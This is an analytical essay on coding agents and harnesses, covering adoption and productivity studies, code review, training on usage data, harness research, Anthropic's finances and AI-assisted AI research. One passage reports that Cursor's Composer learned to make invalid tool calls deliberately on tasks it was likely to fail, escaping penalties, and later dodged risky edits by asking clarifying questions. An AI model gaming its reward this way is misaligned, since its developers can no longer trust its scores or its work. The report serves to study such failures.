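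Traces in public code give some idea of how many developers use each product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) identified about 17,000 adopters of Claude Code and 41,000 of Codex in 2025. Stein's data show the opposite ranking. Among servers with signs of AI help, 3,770 had traces of Claude and 328 had traces of OpenAI's tools.

Neither comparison shows which product has more users, because the two studies cover different groups of developers and each product leaves different traces. Demirer and colleagues counted developers as Claude Code adopters if they had saved a CLAUDE.md configuration file in a public project, which many users never do. They identified Codex by a label it puts on its work.

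Anthropic's February study also measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

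Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. But METR's figure is based on how long a person would need, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. An agent that finishes a five-hour job in 20 minutes has used its full ability in a 20-minute turn. Turns may also be short because people have small jobs to do. The rise in automatic approval is better evidence of an overhang, since users with more experience of the same product give it more freedom.

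### Adoption and profit

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI also stayed about the same, at 37%.

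These numbers don't show whether large firms have profited from adopting agents. The 37% covers organisations of every size and every kind of AI, including chatbots. Large organisations supplied only 595 respondents, so even if every firm in the extra 13 points had just begun to profit from AI, the overall share would have risen by less than five points. Chance alone can move a survey of this size by two or three points. A better test would compare profits at firms that scaled agents with profits at similar firms that didn't.

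Individuals were much more positive, with 80% of respondents saying AI had improved their own productivity. People are poor judges of this, but they may be right, since time saved by one employee doesn't become profit until the firm sells more or spends less. About 20% said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

### Twice as many pull requests

Records of work avoid the problem of self-assessment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests. A pull request contains proposed changes to a codebase, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them into the product.

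The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They based their main figures on the 564 developers with at least three active months. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Not all of that increase came from AI. Output might have risen anyway because of the target, new projects or other changes in the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Starting to use AI accounted for about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more.

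The size of the effect is uncertain. A simpler model, which gives one average effect for all months after adoption, estimates that output rose by 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted estimate 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods underestimate an effect that grows with use. Productive developers may also use AI more, which would make the estimated benefit of accumulated use too large.

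Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target based on pull requests encourages this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. AI may write longer code for the same job, so the line counts can't prove that developers accomplished more. Each pull request also became more expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

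The company was a favourable place to look for gains because it had no limits on AI spending and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant.

### From code to releases

A pull request is a step towards finished software, so gains at that stage may not reach users. Demirer and colleagues tracked work beyond the pull request, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each AI adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time of year one year earlier. The earlier year matters because someone who seems not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately.

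These are their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that developers offer to users, rose by only 30%. The increase in pull requests is somewhat higher than the raw increase that He and colleagues found, so the two studies roughly agree on pull requests, the stage they both measured.

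Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A while all other inputs stay fixed, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the next stage initially depends on the previous one, and σ is how easily more of the previous stage's output can replace effort at the next. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because somebody still has to decide which changes belong together, check them and prepare a release.

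The estimate of σ comes from the same decline that the model explains, so it can't confirm that human effort is the cause. Developers may also be putting more into each release, in which case output has risen by more than the 30% increase in releases. The release figure covers only about 3,000 of the 41,000 Codex adopters, because the method requires a developer to have made at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption.

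Data from app stores support the idea that much of the extra code has had little effect on users. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, however good they are.

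None of these measures includes software that a company writes for itself, which may save money without appearing on GitHub or in an app store. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with coding agents.

### Review as a bottleneck

Reviewing code is slow because the reviewer has to understand what the code does. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell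 from 39% to 21%.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, with author, month and size held constant.

The lighter review didn't cause a visible drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and soon after merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. But some defects take months to appear. Reviewers also learn the code by reading it, and a company could lose that knowledge without any effect on these measures.

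*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. It found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the review rate for those with traces typically differed by 8 percentage points.

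Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap, which suggests a few prolific contributors accounted for it. The much higher rate of unreviewed work in *On Autopilot?* may have a similar explanation, since many open-source projects have an owner who merges changes alone. Neither result proves that AI itself makes people review less.

A faster agent stops helping the engineer with the coupon bug once the fix is waiting for a colleague's approval. At that point, a tool that made changes easier to check could raise output more than another improvement in writing code, even if it left P* for bug fixing unchanged.

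### Did models or infrastructure cause the growth?

New models, harness features and connections arrived in the same months, so any of them could have caused a rise in usage. For example, Demirer and colleagues show that adoption of Claude Code climbed sharply around 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also made Claude Code generally available that day, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise came from the better model and how much from wider access to the harness.

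Codex offers slightly clearer evidence that a new affordance can attract users without a new model. Its adoption jumped in early June 2025, when OpenAI let its agents use the internet, two months before the release of GPT-5. However, Codex was less than three weeks old at the time and might have grown quickly anyway.

The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone should have produced sudden jumps, and infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. But if people take several weeks to adopt each new model or learn what it can do, an increase caused entirely by better models would also look smooth.

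He and colleagues tested directly for jumps in output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They then repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, when none of those three came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method was probably measuring the general rise in use. August was an imperfect choice, because Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out that month. Either way, the study can't show how much the better models contributed.

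Mazin Gilbert, the Agentic AI Foundation's executive director, said at a conference in Tokyo in September 2026 that token prices had fallen by more than 90% in a year while consumption had risen about fiftyfold, according to @IT. If so, some of the growth came from people using agents for tasks that had previously cost too much. Token prices can fall because of more efficient models, better hardware or competition, even if the best agent gets no better.

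Even perfect records wouldn't always give a single figure for how much a new model or a new harness contributed. Suppose a team closes 10 tickets a week with an old model in an old harness. It closes 12 with only the harness updated, 15 with only the model updated, and 24 with both. Updating the harness adds two tickets if it happens before the model update and nine if it happens after. Something like this probably happens in practice, since Hu and colleagues found that on some open-ended programming benchmarks, a more complex harness helped only with newer models. In such cases, it makes sense to report the results for all four combinations.

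To get those four results outside a laboratory, a company would have to give teams the new model and the new harness at randomly chosen times. For each task, it would also need to record the model, the harness version, the connected tools, the cost and whether the result was still in use some months later. He and colleagues doubt that records of which model each developer used would be enough without controlled timing, because developers adopt each new model gradually while also using AI more. Running the same four combinations on a fixed set of tasks, alongside the best existing setup, would show whether any of them had also raised P*.

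A trial of a protocol such as MCP would assign half the teams to use it and the other half to write their own connectors. It would also have to record the time and labour each team spent getting a connection to work.

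## How deployment feeds back into stronger models

A deployment gain doesn't change P* immediately, but it can help raise it later. Wide use of agents gives developers records to train on and revenue to spend on computing power, and it may help AI researchers who use the agents work faster. MCP could therefore contribute to a stronger agent next year, even if it doesn't improve the current best one.

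### From finished jobs to practice tasks

A practice task for reinforcement learning needs a starting state, an instruction and a grader. For the coupon bug, these could be the code before the fix, the engineer's request, and the test suite with an extra test for an empty coupon field. With permission to use this material, a developer could have a new model try to fix the bug many times, each time in a fresh copy of the code.

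Many agent-training systems use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares attempts at the same task with each other. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, use groups of six attempts, each with a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆)/6.

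If two of six attempts succeed, the average reward is 1/3, so each success has an advantage of +2/3 and each failure has an advantage of −1/3. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all six fail, every advantage is zero and the task provides no training signal.

Harnesses can therefore raise capability in a way that a test with fixed weights can't detect. Qwen3-8B failed the *Blow Out* question in all 128 attempts with its original harness, so training on that question with that harness would probably have taught the model nothing. If a different harness lets the model succeed occasionally, training can reinforce the successful attempts.

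Training also requires an exact record of the tokens the model generated. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a proxy that sits between an unmodified coding harness and the model and records each token as the model produces it. Harnesses often shorten or rewrite the conversation between calls, so the system matches its successive versions and trains only on tokens the model generated.

A tool-connection protocol can save work at the start of this process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an MCP server's list of tools can serve as the action space for training, meaning the set of moves open to the agent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, built training software on this idea. For a new kind of work, the user names the MCP servers, writes the instruction and chooses a grader, and some tasks also need code to set up their starting state. The researchers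 trained GPT-OSS-20B on three kinds of work without changing the rest of the software:

| Type of work | Success rate, start of training | Success rate, end | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | About 11% | About 43% | 13,000 to 33,000 |
| Researching hard questions on the web | About 22% | About 52% | Under 3,000 to about 40,000 |
| Using shopping, banking and other applications | About 48% | About 55% | 1,000 to over 5,000 |

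These success rates come from the training runs, so they don't show how well the agents would do on new problems. The responses also became much longer, which means the trained agents did more work per attempt. MCP was convenient but didn't cause the improvement, since the bug-fixing agent had only a shell, which other training systems connect without MCP.

Tools that change something are harder to train on than tools that only read. The web-research agent could use ordinary search and page-reading servers. But if hundreds of attempts edited the same database, they would overwrite each other's work and make the rewards wrong, so Luo and colleagues gave each attempt its own copy of the environment. Their shopping and banking applications were synthetic. No company would let an agent still in training file thousands of practice tickets in its real tracker, so most MCP servers that take actions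 can probably be used for training only after someone builds a copy of the service behind them.

### What developers disclose about training on use

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their data, including Claude Code sessions, may be used to improve future models. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years. It says the data will help future models improve at skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning. The policy excludes business plans and API use, so the heaviest commercial users contribute revenue but not, under these terms, training data. It also doesn't say how much the permitted sessions improve a model.

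Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, has published more detail about its own model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if the results are good.

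In a randomised comparison of versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These improvements are small, and they reflect how well the agent satisfied people on the jobs they already gave it. An agent could improve on both measures without fixing any bug that it couldn't fix before.

Rewards based on real use can also reinforce unwanted behavior. Cursor's system at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues changed the rewards in both cases. They argue that such cheating is easier to catch with real users than in simulation, where a cheating model just gets a higher score.

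Other developers disclose less. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't published how it trains models for Codex. Outsiders therefore know that at least one developer of the models that set P* collects agent sessions from consenting users, but they can't tell how much those sessions add to what the company could produce with tasks written for training.

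### Tuning a model to one harness

When a developer trains a model inside a harness, the model may learn to solve harder problems or merely to use that harness properly. *Polar* (2026) illustrates the difference with results from reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model inside several unmodified coding harnesses. In Codex, which was unfamiliar to the model, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 26.4%. It rose from 29.8% to 34.6% in Claude Code, and from 34.6% to 35.2% in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's own developer.

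Even after a 22.6-point gain, the trained model in Codex still scored well below the untrained model in Qwen Code. The model's best score across these three harnesses rose by only 0.6 points. Most of the gain in Codex was probably skill at operating Codex, which helps people who have to use Codex but does little to raise P*.

Lee and colleagues separated these effects more directly. They distinguished task competence, the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a problem, from interface competence, the ability to carry out the solution in a particular harness. To teach only interface competence, they wrote instructions that spelled out every operation, so the model only had to execute them. They call this method harness rehearsal. To teach only task competence, they trained the model on successful runs recorded in other harnesses. In both cases, the model imitated finished transcripts rather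 than learning through trial and error, as in reinforcement learning.

On a benchmark of tool calls over several turns, Qwen3-4B scored 8.5% with runs from other harnesses alone, 32.5% with rehearsal alone, and 58.8% with both. The model had evidently learned something from the other harnesses' runs, but it couldn't use most of that until it had also learned the interface. If this holds for larger models, sessions recorded in Claude Code could help an agent that runs in a different harness, provided its developer also trains it on that harness.

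Training by imitation in a single harness sometimes reduced a model's performance in other harnesses almost to zero. Reinforcement learning in a single harness did not cause such a collapse. Some developers vary the harness during training. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot did so for Kimi K3, and *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 18 harness configurations.

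Le and colleagues tested this idea themselves, with disappointing results. They first trained Qwen3-8B on example transcripts, then applied reinforcement learning to 5,543 recorded runs from four harnesses. Reinforcement learning added 0.48 or 0.77 points on SWE-bench Verified, depending on how they grouped the rewards, and the larger gain was not statistically significant. In a fifth harness not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. The choice of harness mattered far more, with the best of the four scoring 7.13 points higher than the worst.

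The model was small, solved fewer than one task in ten in every harness, and learned from old recordings rather than fresh attempts. A frontier developer with more tasks and compute may well do better. But the experiment shows that training on many agent runs doesn't automatically produce a stronger agent.

Composer 2.5 is the best evidence that such training can reach the frontier. Cursor built it by training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on more complex practice environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked first on a set of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks and third on a broader index of coding agents, both run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The first-place result suggests that P* rose on those tasks. However, Cursor also trained the model further on a large body of code, so the rankings don't show how much of the improvement came from practice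 in an agent harness.

### Teaching a model to do without its harness

If a model could learn to do internally whatever its harness does for it, developers could train the benefits of each good harness into the next model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this with models small enough to train from scratch. Gai, Block and Risteski trained a base model, put it in a harness and recorded what the combination did. They then trained a student model on the recordings to match the combination without a harness.

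One task used Dyck languages, strings of properly nested brackets, with 64 symbols and four types of bracket. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. One harness used a verifier to score each step and undid steps that made success less likely. The other harness, used for Sokoban, kept a list of positions and always explored the most promising one next.

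No student the same size as the base model, about 680,000 parameters, performed as well as the harnessed model. A student trained from scratch on the recordings did worse than the base model without a harness. One that started from the base model's weights ended up close to the base model. More recordings, longer training and different recording formats changed little.

Students ranged from 100,000 to 11.5 million parameters. Larger ones did better, and sufficiently large ones matched and then exceeded the harnessed model. Students of the original size could also learn a simpler harness, which deleted a fixed number of symbols when the verifier found an error, and they matched its performance on bracket strings like those in the training data. On an arithmetic task with 20 steps, a model that wrote out 19 or 20 of the steps needed no harness, while one that wrote out only a few fell far behind.

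Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a result from complexity theory. The problem is to determine whether any route leads from start to finish on a map of N places joined by one-way streets. A harness can solve it using a model that answers only whether a street runs from one given place to another. The harness needs at most N² of these answers and a list of the places it has reached. Without the harness, the model would have to answer from the whole map at once. The researchers prove that a model of fixed depth can't do this for every map, even if it may write a short chain of reasoning first. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed but unproven conjecture, which roughly means that circuits of fixed depth can't solve all search problems of this type.

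The proof covers only short reasoning, whose permitted length grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, the limit would be some small multiple of 20 steps. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

The same pattern appeared on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model. Its harness generated many separate solutions and had the model merge them in stages. The model solved about 31% of the problems on its own and 43.6% with 85 calls in the harness. The best student of the same size reached about 36% in one pass, recovering roughly 40% of the harness's gain. A student with 4 billion parameters matched the harness's score, but it presumably started from a higher score, so its result doesn't show how much it learned from the recordings.

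Long transcripts are also a practical obstacle. Gai and colleagues put the same harness around QED-Nano, a strong small model for mathematical proofs, and found no clear gain with up to seven calls. They saw a clear gain only with a much larger tree of calls, whose transcript would have been over five times as long as the context window they considered for training.

If these results carry over to frontier models, developers can train a harness's benefit into the weights mainly when they also build a bigger model or let it reason for longer, as they often do between generations. A new model that only matches the old model in its harness gives the same performance with one call instead of 85. P* rises only if the new model in its own best harness outperforms the old model in its harness, and these experiments did not test the students in a harness.

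### From revenue to computing power

Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares in the United States. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose because the company's own valuation rose. These are its figures for the first half of the year:

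| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $693 million |

In the second quarter of 2026, the company made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion. Hindustan Times attributes much of the revenue growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. This account supports a link between agents and compute purchases, but it combines Claude Code with other products, so it can't provide a figure for coding agents alone.

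Second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion equals about $46 billion a year. Press reports before the filing gave higher annual run rates, citing unnamed sources. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the run-rate figure in the filing is blank, so the filing doesn't confirm any of them.

Although investors have put a great deal of money into Anthropic, customers have apparently covered most of its spending so far, which includes compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If so, it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money, while customers paid it more than $21 billion between the start of 2023 and June 2026.

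That may not continue. Kahawatungu puts the total for the compute contracts named in the filing at roughly $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments at about $800 billion. Tully (2026) refers to a "$441 billion asterisk" in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The three totals presumably count different obligations. The middle one, $637 billion, equals nearly 14 years of revenue at the second quarter's rate. Anthropic evidently signed the contracts because it expected much more revenue, so adoption affects compute purchases partly through forecasts of what customers will pay.

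The link between compute and capability is the weakest. The $8.95 billion covers running models for customers as well as training new ones. A chip answering an engineer's request can't train a model at the same time, so a surge in use can slow training when chips are scarce. Performance also rises slowly with compute.

In the earlier made-up example, each doubling of training compute adds five points to a benchmark score. Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.8-fold in a year, or almost two doublings, which would add nearly ten points if training compute grew in proportion and prices stayed the same. If MCP brought in 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and the company would have bought 1% less compute without it, MCP's contribution would be about 0.07 points. Money from agents as a whole can therefore raise the frontier a good deal even though any one tool's contribution is too small to measure.

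### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to build the next Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before it first previewed Claude Code in February 2025. The models also improved greatly over this period, so the increase isn't due to the harness alone.

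In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece, so an independent rating might give a different percentage.

Both numbers are measures of how widely Anthropic uses Claude, and neither is a measure of speed. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

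1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI makes this ten times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. If writing code took no time, the factor would be only 1.43, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time, the speed-up would be 1.35, assuming that this work used to take 26% of the time. To double the pace, AI has to eliminate at least half of the total time.

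Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that the feedback from AI into AI research is not yet self-sustaining.

AI can make research noticeably faster long before the feedback becomes self-sustaining. As a hypothetical example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 4% improvement, which in turn produces 1.6%, and so on. The improvements total about 16.7% before the feedback dies out. If each improvement instead led to another at least as large, progress would continue without any new push from outside.

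These findings describe September 2026 and might not hold for long, since the share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Anthropic intends to go further. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, the core of the business plan. A company selling shares has a reason to sound confident about this, but also legal reasons to be careful.

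An AI company can speed up its own research with tools it hasn't widely deployed. Anthropic could have used Claude Code internally for years without selling it and had the same benefit. A public release speeds up research further only by helping researchers elsewhere or by letting the company learn from its customers. Anthropic's figures are therefore evidence that a working harness can speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence that releasing one does.

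### Models that improve harnesses

Models can already do one part of AI research, harness design, largely on their own, because a harness is ordinary code and a benchmark can score each revision. Agentic Harness Engineering, a system described by Barbaste and colleagues, started with a harness that had only a shell and revised it until the agent solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The improvement came from tools, memory and middleware rather than the system prompt, and the harness also worked with other model families.

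Wang and colleagues found that plain repeated attempts did at least as well as automatic revision on command-line tasks, which is a reason for caution. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by extra attempts. On 72 planning tasks not used to develop the harness, Kimi K3 scored 0.402 with a bare harness and 0.451 with an evolved one, while its average number of steps fell from 23.3 to 10.1. The gain is modest, but it evidently didn't come from taking more steps.

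Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) improved the harness and the weights together in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs while GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, studied its attempts and proposed new tools and automatic reminders. The system kept a proposal only if it raised the success rate or the share of attempts useful for training, without lowering the other. A different model wrote short skills that explained why a repair strategy applied without giving the answer.

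These are the success rates on three sets of programming tasks, in per cent. All scores are without the skills:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in a minimal harness | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning in OpenHands | 51.4 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| Weights and harness improved together | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |

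The timing of the harness changes mattered. Late in training, the model ran fewer tests before submitting its work, although it had testing tools and reminders to use them. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the tool that prepares a submission to run the tests automatically. When Tang and colleagues instead evolved the harness fully before training, final scores were 2.4 to 4.3 points lower.

The skills improved the model's weights, since the gains remained after the researchers removed the skills. More explicit hints, which named the code to change, made the model more successful during training, but once they were removed it did worse than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model still needed the new tools, because removing them lowered its score by up to 7.7 points. As in the experiments by Gai and colleagues, training moved some, but not all, of the harness's benefit into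 the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol did the engineering for a much weaker model with 9 billion parameters, so this isn't yet a model improving itself. The resulting agent scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 63.7% that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. To raise P*, a frontier model would have to improve the harness in which it already performs best. The closest example so far is Claude Opus 4.8 rewriting its own tools for the ARC-AGI-3 games, though another pairing of model and harness had already done better.

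### How long the feedback takes

Because of these effects, a tool can leave P* unchanged this month but raise it over the next two years. The distinction between capability and deployment gains holds at any given date, but it is a less reliable guide to the future the further ahead one looks.

Training on usage data can change a model within hours, as it does at Cursor, but only slightly. Larger changes generally have to wait for the next major training run, probably some months away. Anthropic keeps consenting users' sessions for up to five years, so one session could contribute to several generations of models. This feedback blurs the distinction between raising capability and speeding deployment more for harnesses than for MCP. A widely used harness supplies both the practice tasks and the setting the model practises in, whereas MCP mostly saves the labour of connecting tools. But much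 of what a model learns in one harness may be how to operate that harness.

Revenue from deployment takes longer to improve models. A company can rent existing chips with new revenue within months, but new data centres take years to build, and Anthropic's planned spending with Google runs through 2033. Revenue is still probably the largest effect of wide use on the frontier, because the sums are so large and every paying customer adds to them, including business customers whose sessions Anthropic's policy excludes from training. This effect weakens the distinction between raising capability and speeding deployment for the spread of agents as a whole, but hardly at all for a single protocol or feature.

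A better harness speeds up research as soon as the developer's own staff can use it, though the next model benefits later. This blurs the distinction between a better harness and a better model, since the harness helps to build the model. Public release adds much less to capability in this way, because the developer can use its harness without releasing it.

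## Judging spillover to rival developers

When a developer releases a tool, other developers may speed up their own progress by learning from it, using it or copying it. This is called spillover. It matters most for a company that wants AI progress to go more slowly than its rivals would like. Anthropic has described itself in roughly those terms, and it has since released MCP and Claude Code.

### Anthropic's 2023 statement

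Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists capabilities research as one of the company's three kinds of research and defines it as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, such as making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning. Anthropic generally didn't publish this work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it publicly only after the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

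Anthropic also wrote that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It weighed that risk against the danger that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Both sentences are narrower than people tend to remember. The first gives a reason for not publishing research, but doesn't promise to stop building better models. Critics have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise to stay behind the frontier. Some early investors believed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made that promise in private, but it isn't in the 2023 statement.

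Anthropic's website still included the wording about capabilities progress in July 2026. Two months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had come to believe over the previous few months that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

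Some responses to the September essay depended on the difference between capability and deployment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed the call, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, P* would keep rising inside the companies while outsiders waited. Spillover would probably fall too, because rivals would learn less from each other.

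### Does the statement cover harnesses and protocols?

Anthropic's definition of capabilities research refers to AI systems, and a harness is part of a system, so work on a harness that makes an agent better at many kinds of task would seem to count. A programming harness fits less well because the definition requires general improvement, although programming is useful for a great many tasks. Amodei's sentence from 2026 refers to models. Read literally, it would allow Anthropic to improve Claude Code as fast as it liked, provided the weights stayed the same, but he probably didn't intend to distinguish models from systems.

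MCP is easier to classify. It hardly counts as capabilities research, because it doesn't make any model or harness better at using tools, but it clearly speeds up deployment. Whether that conflicts with the 2023 sentence on deployment depends on whether the agents MCP connects are dangerous. Anthropic wrote at the time that existing systems posed no imminent concern.

Neither release clearly breaks the 2023 statement. But a company can follow the statement's exact wording and still speed up its rivals, so it is more useful to ask what each release gave them.

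### Three questions about a release

The first question is whether the gain is in capability or deployment. Spillover depends on what a particular rival can reach, so P*, the best success rate anyone can reach, is not enough to answer this. Suppose the leading developer's agent solves 60% of a set of tasks and a rival's agent solves 45%. The leader publishes its harness, and the rival's agent now solves 55%. P* is still 60%, so the release is a deployment gain for the world as a whole, but it is a capability gain for the rival, which now trails the leader by five points instead of 15.

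Which developers receive the gain depends on how much they can learn. In a discussion of Anthropic's statement in 2023, one commenter ranked a developer's options from least to most by how much they speed up AI development: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, generating public excitement with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers.

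Another commenter in that discussion thought that even holding a product back might not help much, since word of Claude's abilities had apparently reached OpenAI. The commenter guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that a Claude demonstration had helped to prompt ChatGPT. A third commenter pointed out that knowing something is possible is sometimes most of what a rival needs. News of a success is enough for others to start copying it if there is an obvious way to do the task, but if the method involves a clever trick, rivals learn only that there is something to look for.

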